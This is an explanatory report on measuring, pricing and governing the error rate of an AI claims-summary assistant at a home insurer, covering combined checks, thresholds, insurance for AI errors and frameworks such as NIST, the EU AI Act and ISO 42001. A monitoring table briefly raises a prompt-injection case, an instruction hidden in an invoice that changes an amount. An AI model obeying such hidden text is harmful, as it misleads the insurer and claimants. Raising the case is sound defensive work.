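Multiplying the miss rates of two checks can give a good estimate of how often both miss a fault, when the checks are of different kinds. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test with 416 planted faults. A checker based on fixed rules caught 71%, and a majority vote of language models caught 87%. Based on the product of their miss rates, the two together would be expected to catch 96%, and they caught 97%.

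Two language models are less likely to complement each other this well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors overlap more between accurate models, so upgrading both the assistant and the grader could make the grader less useful as a second check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a check accepts the system's actual errors. The insurer can send the same faulty records through the grader and the handlers, and count how many get past both.

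### Rare and expensive faults

The $60,000 average could come from 30 mistakes of about $2,000 each, or from many small ones and an occasional very large one. Suppose a fault leads to a $5 million lawsuit once every ten years on average. That adds about $42,000 a month to the expected loss. But any given year has a 90% chance of no such lawsuit, so an insurer that calculates its average cost from last year's mistakes will probably leave this loss out.

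One response is to give bad outcomes extra weight. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models insurance for AI agents, scores a task as 60% of the average risk of its steps plus 40% of the average risk of the worst fifth. A task with four steps at 0.1 and one at 0.9 averages 0.26 but scores about 0.52. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the method only works for risks that someone has already quantified.

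For severe harms, Srivastava asks for a stress scenario, which states its assumptions but needs no probability. For example, a model update might cause the assistant to omit the limiting fact from all 2,000 files that contain one that month. If handlers miss 80% of the omissions and half of those lead to a wrong payment of $4,200, the insurer loses about $3.4 million, or 56 times its usual monthly estimate. The insurer can then ask whether it would notice the problem within a day or a month, and whether it could recover the money.

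### Thresholds, alarms and withdrawal

The same calculation can be reversed to find the highest acceptable fault rate. Suppose the insurer will accept an expected loss of $80,000 a month. Each percentage point of the fault rate costs $20,000, so the limit is 4%.

Srivastava would treat a claim that the rate is below 4% as supported only if the upper end of the confidence interval is 4% or lower. The review that found 12 faults in 400 records doesn't support the claim, because its interval reaches 5.2%. With the same sample size and the 95% Wilson interval, 8 faults or fewer would support it, 24 or more would put the whole interval above 4%, and 9 to 23 would be inconclusive. A review of 1,600 records that found the same 3% rate would narrowly support the claim.

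The insurer could also divide the $80,000 among kinds of fault. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar "risk budget" that limits the risk each component of an AI system contributes.

Alarms should cover the escape rate as well as the fault rate. If handlers' catch rate falls from 60% to 45%, the expected loss rises to $82,500 and exceeds the limit, even though the assistant's fault rate hasn't changed.

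A cut-off that works on test data may not work in use. One of Fox and colleagues' graders flagged 6.2% of sound notes in their benchmark, but 44.2% of real notes in which a panel had found no problems. Some of those flags may have been right, since the panel could have missed things, but at that rate an insurer with 50,000 records a month would have to read about 22,000 of them. A stricter cut-off reduced the share of notes flagged from 44.2% to 5.2% among those without known problems, but also from 85.1% to 32.2% among those with a confirmed omission.

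#### How many records should people read?

Reading a claim file in full takes about five minutes and might cost $5. The expected loss is $1.20 per record, so reading every file would cost more than it could save. Reading just the files that the grader flags is a better use of the money.

In the earlier example, the grader flags 1,200 faulty records. If it also flags 3% of the 48,500 sound ones, staff must read 2,655 files, which costs about $13,000. Of the 600 faults that handlers miss, the grader flags 390. Catching all of those would prevent about 20 wrong decisions and save $39,000. The other 210 faults would still cost $21,000 a month. An insurer that had multiplied the miss rates would have estimated this remaining cost at $12,000.

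Partial checks can be worthwhile too. *Counting the Bandages* gave AI reviewers drafts with nine lines to check, at three minutes a line, and counted each escaped error as ten hours lost. On those figures, checking every line saves time overall when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. One look-up caught 32% of the errors, because the reviewers often chose the right line, so checking a single line saves time when more than about 1.6% of drafts contain an error. For the insurer, that might mean checking only the amount and the injury field against the file.

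Staff would still read a random sample of unflagged records as well, to measure what the grader misses.

#### When to withdraw the system

Apart from any legal duty to act, the insurer should decide in advance what would make it stop using the assistant. Once the assistant is saving money every month, there will always be a reason to wait for one more review. A simple set of rules might be:

| Event | Response |
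|---|---|
| The fault rate's whole interval is above 4% | Staff write the records until a retest passes |
| The interval includes 4% | Review more records, and don't give the assistant new tasks |
| A handler acts on a record that wrongly says nobody was hurt | Staff fill in the injury field until the insurer finds the cause |
| Nobody has tested handlers' catch rate for six months | Treat the loss estimate as out of date |

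Limiting the assistant to 10% of claims would cut the expected loss by about 90%, but it wouldn't make a claimant in that 10% any safer. Srivastava therefore doesn't consider a volume limit sufficient when severe harm is possible and the evidence is incomplete. The insurer would also need a tested safeguard that stops the harm from reaching people.

### Scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5

Many organisations score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, multiply the two scores, and deal with the highest results first. This simpler method takes an afternoon and needs no data, but multiplying the scores can put risks in the wrong order.

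Suppose each level covers a factor of ten. A likelihood of 3 means 1 to 10 cases a month, and 4 means 10 to 100. An impact of 2 means $100 to $1,000 per case, and 3 means $1,000 to $10,000.

| Risk | Cases a month | Cost per case | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary names the wrong builder | 90 | $900 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $81,000 |
| The record has the wrong amount | 2 | $1,500 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $3,000 |

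The second risk gets the higher score, although its expected loss is 27 times smaller. This happens partly because each level covers such a wide range and partly because the scores are multiplied. When each level is ten times the one below, adding the scores makes more sense. Both risks then score 6, which correctly places them between $1,000 and $100,000 but doesn't show which is larger.

Srivastava never multiplies scores of this kind. For harms without a natural price, such as damage to a company's reputation, R-BED instead lets assessors estimate the probability that the harm reaches a stated level.

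The best argument for scoring is that reliable probabilities are often missing, particularly for the worst harms. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, argue that qualitative assessments are generally broader and can uncover problems that fixed tests would miss. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites a more fundamental objection, that calculating probabilities may not suit AI because failures can emerge from interactions between people and technology rather than from random faults in components. At the insurer, for example, handlers may check the assistant's work less as it improves, so a lower fault rate can raise the escape rate.

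These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure such as $60,000, but a score doesn't avoid the problem. Someone who rates a risk's likelihood as 2 has also estimated a probability, but in a form that is harder for others to challenge.

A rough calculation with ranges is usually better. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* shows one in which every term is a round power of ten:

10^6.5 × 10⁻² × 10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 10^4.5 = 10⁴

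The calculation multiplies five terms, including a benchmark failure rate, the scale of the platform and the severity of a case, to get an expected liability of about $10,000 a year. The paper presents this figure as a demonstration rather than a usable estimate. If all five terms were too low by a factor of three, the true figure would be 243 times higher. But readers can see and replace each assumption. Scores are still useful for deciding which possible harms on a long list are worth measuring and which can wait.

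### How insurers price AI errors

Companies that insure against AI errors face the same calculation with their own money at stake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report written partly by staff of insurers and AI companies, outlines a formula for the premium. The formula multiplies severity, probability and exposure, where exposure is how much the customer uses AI. It then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once, and divides by 1 minus the profit margin.

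The home insurer's expected loss is $720,000 a year. If the first two adjustments change nothing, the third adds 20%, and the profit margin is 10%, the premium would be $720,000 × 1.2 / 0.9, or $960,000. The adjustment for simultaneous losses is the hardest to set. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments run on three companies' models, so a defect in one model could lead to claims from many customers in the same week.

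Insurers normally estimate probability from past claims, but AI has little claims history. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI barely appear. Trout and colleagues would instead use ordinary performance tests to estimate how often a system fails, and deliberate attacks to estimate how badly. Tests describe the current system, whereas old claims may involve models no longer in use. But testing the assistant alone gives only its fault rate, so an insurer that set prices from that rate would still have to guess the escape rate.

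Mosaic Insurance and Munich Re already offer up to €15 million in cover for losses when an AI system misses an agreed accuracy target, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. One such target requires a fraud detector to identify at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Before offering cover, the insurers want historical data comparing the system's predictions with actual outcomes.

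Munich Re's *ai self* describes insurance for a bank that uses AI to value property. The insurance pays only for losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. Munich Re considers AI insurance suited to frequent, small errors that add up to a large loss.

Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions for AI are spreading through general and professional liability policies. A company would therefore need to read its existing policy to know whether it covers the $5 million lawsuit.

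Insurance tied to an accuracy target can also leave losses uninsured. The home insurer might have a policy that pays out only when the assistant's accuracy falls below 97%. If the assistant's errors happened to fall on the month's largest claims, losses could multiply while accuracy stayed at 97%, and the policy would pay nothing.

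## What do risk frameworks and laws ask organisations to measure?

The main frameworks for AI risk do not set a maximum error rate or require a particular metric. They mostly prescribe a process in which an organisation decides what to measure, justifies the choice, keeps measuring and acts on the results. The insurer chose its own limit of 4% faulty records, and could have chosen 1% or 10% under these frameworks.

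| Framework | Legal force | Names a metric? | Sets a numerical limit? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Only as examples | No | The organisation |
| NIST generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | Voluntary | No | No | The organisation |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (accuracy) | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No, only an "appropriate" level | The system's provider, which must declare both |
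| EU AI Act, Article 72 (monitoring in use) | Binding, in practice from the same dates | No | No | The system's provider |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with optional certification | No | No | The organisation |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Not enforceable, and excludes generative AI | No | No | The bank |

### NIST's MEASURE function

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. An organisation assigns responsibilities under GOVERN, describes the system and lists its risks under MAP, assesses those risks under MEASURE, and decides what to do about them under MANAGE. In the burst pipe case, MAP would include listing the risk that a summary omits a fact that limits cover. MEASURE would involve finding out how often that happens, and MANAGE would involve deciding whether to fix the assistant, restrict it or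 stop using it.

NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook that accompanies the framework, advises organisations to start with their most significant risks. It also advises them to define acceptable limits for performance, such as how errors are distributed, and to plan corrections in case the system goes outside those limits. They should record the metrics they considered but didn't use, and any risks they won't measure, with reasons. This makes it harder to drop an awkward metric quietly. For example, the insurer would have to explain why it replaced its omission rate with the more flattering rate of handlers' corrections.

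Following NIST's suggestions, the insurer could compare the assistant's performance before and after release, and measure how competently its handlers work with it. NIST also recommends looking beyond averages for clusters of costly failures, and tracking how often bugs occur, how severe they are and how long they take to fix.

Under MANAGE, the organisation uses these results to decide whether the system works well enough to stay in use. It also ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and the resources available to deal with them. Ranking a fault with a 3% rate also requires the escape rate and an estimate of the harm. For each important risk, the organisation chooses whether to reduce it, transfer it (for instance by buying insurance), avoid it or accept it. Somebody must also have the authority and the means to switch the system off.

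NIST calls for regular assessments by internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system, by independent assessors, or by both. The insurer's internal audit team would qualify, and so would a colleague who didn't build the assistant but whose bonus depends on the money it saves. NIST's more detailed suggestions partly address such conflicts of interest by including separate testing teams and checks on whether reviewers have enough independence, standing and resources, and whether their incentives encourage them to find problems. NIST ties consultation with outside experts, users and affected communities to the organisation's own risk tolerance, so an organisation with a high tolerance could do very little of it.

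NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That shouldn't affect advice on error rates, although the playbook's suggestion to evaluate a "demographically diverse internal team" may be removed. The playbook still cites bank guidance from 2011 that US regulators have since replaced. An organisation that bases its procedures on the framework should record which version it used.

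### What NIST advises on false outputs

NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1 (2024), applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It uses "confabulation" for false content that a system presents confidently and that may mislead users. The term also covers output that departs from the prompt or other input, or contradicts the system's earlier output. NIST prefers it to "hallucination", which can suggest that software has human characteristics.

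This definition covers the invented plumber but not the omission of the ten empty weeks, so an insurer that measured only confabulation would miss one of its most expensive faults. The word "confidently" is also ambiguous. It isn't clear whether "a plumber may have confirmed the burst pipe" would count, but reviewers can apply the insurer's own test by checking whether the file supports the statement.

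NIST's advice on measuring confabulation is sensible but general. It recommends that organisations check the sources and citations in outputs before release and during use. It also recommends testing claims about a system's abilities with empirically supported methods, and not drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests. NIST doesn't specify how to split a text into claims or which denominator to use, so two organisations could follow all of this advice and still report confabulation rates that aren't comparable.

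### Accuracy and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most of its measurement duties on the providers of high-risk systems. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state the accuracy level and metric in the instructions for use. The Act lets the provider choose the metric, although the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

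Article 72 requires providers to collect, document and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life after sale, and to use the data to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Some of the data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers' data matters because a provider testing its own product can't see, for example, which claims an insurer paid by mistake.

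#### When the rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules a few days before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes employment, education and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Commission may limit Article 15 for some of those products if the existing rules protect people at least as well.

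Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the EU didn't postpone. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet. A system already on the market when those rules take effect will generally stay outside the Act unless its design later changes significantly. Providers that regularly replace the underlying model will therefore have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

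The EU also dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. The EU argues that this lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. However, it will probably make their results harder to compare.

#### The missing standards

Much of the practical detail should come from harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. A provider that follows one gains a legal presumption that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The EU cites delays to these standards as a main reason for the postponement. The amending regulation calls for supporting measures to be ready "in due time" but sets no date for the standards. Until the standards or the Commission's planned guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 appear, providers have no agreed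 test of whether a level of accuracy is appropriate.

The home insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act, because the list of sensitive uses covers insurance only for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Paul, Weiss, a law firm, reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, which may settle some borderline cases. Classification depends on a system's purpose rather than its error rate, so a claims assistant that is wrong 20% of the time could fall outside the high-risk rules while a health insurance pricing system that is wrong 1% of the time falls within them.

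### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, including policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. The organisation must decide what to monitor and measure, which methods to use, and when to measure and analyse the results. It must also run internal audits with auditors chosen for their objectivity, and senior managers must review how well these processes are working.

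An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. A certificate would show that the insurer has and follows a process for finding and treating AI risks, but not whether 3% or 13% of its records are faulty. A customer who wants to know the fault rate should ask for the latest review and its sample size.

The standard and the EU Act may also cover different systems. Rao and colleagues cite an assessment that found ISO standards differ from the Act on what counts as an AI system.

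### US bank guidance excludes generative AI

Banks have managed the risk of faulty models for longer than most industries, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and AI agents in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, which fits a credit-scoring model much better than one that writes summaries. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance jointly with two other US regulators on 17 April, replacing the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7.

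Banks set their own performance thresholds under the guidance, which the regulators expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Despite the exclusion, two ideas in the guidance would be useful to the insurer. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. The insurer could follow a sample of claims to the end and check whether the payments were right. It could then measure how often an escaped fault leads to a wrong decision, instead of guessing. "Effective challenge" is critical analysis by experts who know enough to find problems, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough influence to get things changed. Influence matters because a reviewer who finds 80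 faulty records does little good if nobody has to respond.

The guidance also covers models bought from vendors, who may keep their code and data secret. A bank should still monitor such a model's performance and compare its outputs with outcomes. The insurer is in the same position with a rented language model.

Banks' use of generative AI is subject to supervision. The OCC framework for examiners covers AI in areas such as credit decisions, payments and customer service, and includes parts on performance monitoring, testing and independent challenge. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, including ordinary business systems. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's July analysis, reports that the regulators plan a formal request for information on generative AI and agents, so more specific guidance may follow.

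### Why organisations find monitoring difficult

These frameworks leave a great deal to organisations, many of which don't know what to do. NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, sets out the problems. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. It sorted monitoring into six categories:

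| Category | What it checks | A question for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Has the fault rate risen since last quarter? |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Do records arrive on time when the policy database is slow? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do handlers still open the files? |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Can an instruction hidden in an invoice change the amount? |
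| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws and rules | Do summaries include medical details they should leave out? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Do claimants with handwritten forms wait longer for money? |

Output review, schema checks and hallucination rates mostly belong to the first category. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers' content, which suggests that practitioners worry about them more than researchers have studied them.

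The first gap in methods is a lack of trusted standards. One participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on sale, how to set a baseline, and how far performance should move from it before somebody acts. Another obstacle is that reference labels are often late, expensive or missing in live use. The insurer can produce its own labels by having people read files, but a company whose chatbot gives medical advice may never learn which answers were right.

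No single organisation sees the whole system. The insurer may not know that its provider has changed the model, and the provider doesn't know about the insurer's wrong payments. Confidentiality and privacy rules can stop the two from sharing what they know. Participants also worried about staff who use AI tools through personal accounts. If a handler pastes a claim file into a private chatbot, the insurer will never sample the resulting summary in its review.

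Incentives often discourage monitoring. Companies compete to release products quickly, and they have little reason to report incidents that could embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits. Internal procedures can also cause delays, and one participant described waiting months for approval of a field study. Even willing organisations may lack the money, computing power or qualified staff, and every human reviewer adds to the cost. Cheaper methods have flaws too. Pop-up surveys, for example, tend to get answers only from unhappy users.

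The report is good evidence that practitioners run into these problems, but weaker evidence of how common each one is. The team began with 23 papers and found the rest by following citations and participants' suggestions, so the collection reflects what those people already knew. The report also doesn't recommend metrics or limits, and NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework and Singapore's Starter Kit are more helpful for choosing them.

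### One entry in the insurer's risk register

A risk register lists an organisation's known risks, with a planned response and a responsible person for each. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, describes how technology risk registers can feed into an organisation-wide view of risk. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), recommends describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. Under that approach, a hallucination rate of 1% would be a poor entry because an executive can't compare it with the risk of a flood at head office.

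Here is a full entry for the insurer, using the 4% limit it derived from the losses it will accept:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A handler relies on a faulty record and wrongly pays or refuses a claim |
| Financial effect | About $60,000 a month, with a plausible range of $15,000 to $235,000 |
| Other effects | A family may go without temporary housing, and complaints may damage the insurer's reputation |
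| Metric | Records with at least one fault under the written rubric |
| Denominator | All records the assistant produces in the quarter, including those that software repairs |
| Sample | 1,600 records, picked at random by software across the quarter |
| Reviewer | Two claims specialists who report to internal audit and mark separately, with a senior handler to settle disagreements |
| Threshold | 4%: 48 faulty records or fewer supports the limit, 49 to 79 is inconclusive, and 80 or more is a breach |
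| Linked measure | Handlers catch at least 60% of planted faults, tested every six months |
| Owner | Head of claims |
| Action if inconclusive | Review another 1,600 records, and give the assistant no new tasks |
| Action after a breach | Staff write the records until a retest passes |
| Extra review | After any change to the model, instructions or claim forms |
| Not measured | False statements by claimants that the assistant copies correctly |

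The three results in the threshold row come from the 95% Wilson interval. Even if the true rate is 3%, a sample of 1,600 records will show that the rate is within the limit only a little over half the time, compared with about 86% of the time for a sample of 3,200. The insurer should expect inconclusive quarters and budget for a second batch, or it will be tempted to treat "inconclusive" as a pass.

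Reading each of 1,600 records twice, at $5 a reading, costs $16,000 a quarter, compared with an expected loss of about $180,000. The insurer could reduce this cost by combining human marks with an automated grader's. A monthly control chart is still worthwhile, because the insurer shouldn't wait for the quarterly result before looking into a sudden rise.

The entry includes the linked measure because the 4% limit is based on the assumption that handlers catch 60% of faults. The reviewers report to internal audit because the head of claims, who has the authority to stop using the assistant, also benefits from the money it saves.

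### Should the law set a maximum error rate?

The strongest reason to set legal limits is that organisations may choose lenient ones for themselves. Suppose two insurers use the same assistant, and one accepts a fault rate of 1% while the other accepts 10%. Both could follow every framework in the first table, and a customer would have no way to tell which insurer accepted more faults. The competitive pressure that Rao and colleagues describe favours the insurer that spends less on checking. A legal limit would hold both to the same maximum fault rate and give regulators a definite standard to enforce.

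Some bankers would also welcome more certainty. An opinion piece in American Banker criticises the April guidance for leaving banks to sort out many questions about AI themselves. It cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Few companies were using generative AI in 2021, so the increase may reflect wider use more than worse performance. The lawsuits show that errors and disputes can be costly, but they don't show that a numerical limit would prevent them.

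A single limit for all systems would be hard to justify because the same error rate can cause very different amounts of harm. The insurer's 3% error rate would cost two and a half times as much if the assistant settled claims without handlers. A limit strict enough for that use might needlessly ban the current setup with handlers.

Lawmakers would also have to define the rate. On the SimpleQA test, GPT-5-thinking-mini had an error rate of 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on the denominator. A law that capped "the hallucination rate" at 30% would allow the model under one definition and ban it under the other two. Companies would lobby for the definition that suited them, then work to reduce the measured rate rather than the harm.

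Another opinion piece in American Banker argues that regulators left generative AI out of the bank guidance because it is changing too fast for any fixed framework. This is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against limits on harm. A new kind of model may require a new test, but it doesn't change how often an insurer should accept injured claimants being wrongly recorded as unhurt.

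Rules can also become more rigid in practice than intended. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports feedback that this happened with the 2011 bank guidance, especially at small community banks. That guidance covered principles and process, and a precise numerical requirement would probably be even more likely to become a box-ticking exercise.

On balance, numerical limits make sense only for narrow tasks where the right answer is clear, a mistake does serious harm and everyone can use the same test. The insurer's injury field might qualify. A regulator could keep a secret set of 1,000 files about known injuries, run them through each insurer's system and allow no misses. If a system passed, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate for similar files would be about 0.3%.

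For most other uses, the law could instead standardise what organisations disclose: the metric, the denominator, the sample size, the margin of error and who did the review. Article 15 of the EU Act already requires providers to declare a metric and a level of accuracy. But if a provider declared "97% accuracy" without the other details, its customers wouldn't know whether 97% of the records were right or 97% of the fields. If each record had seven fields and errors were independent, 97% accuracy by field would mean that only about 81% of records were entirely correct.
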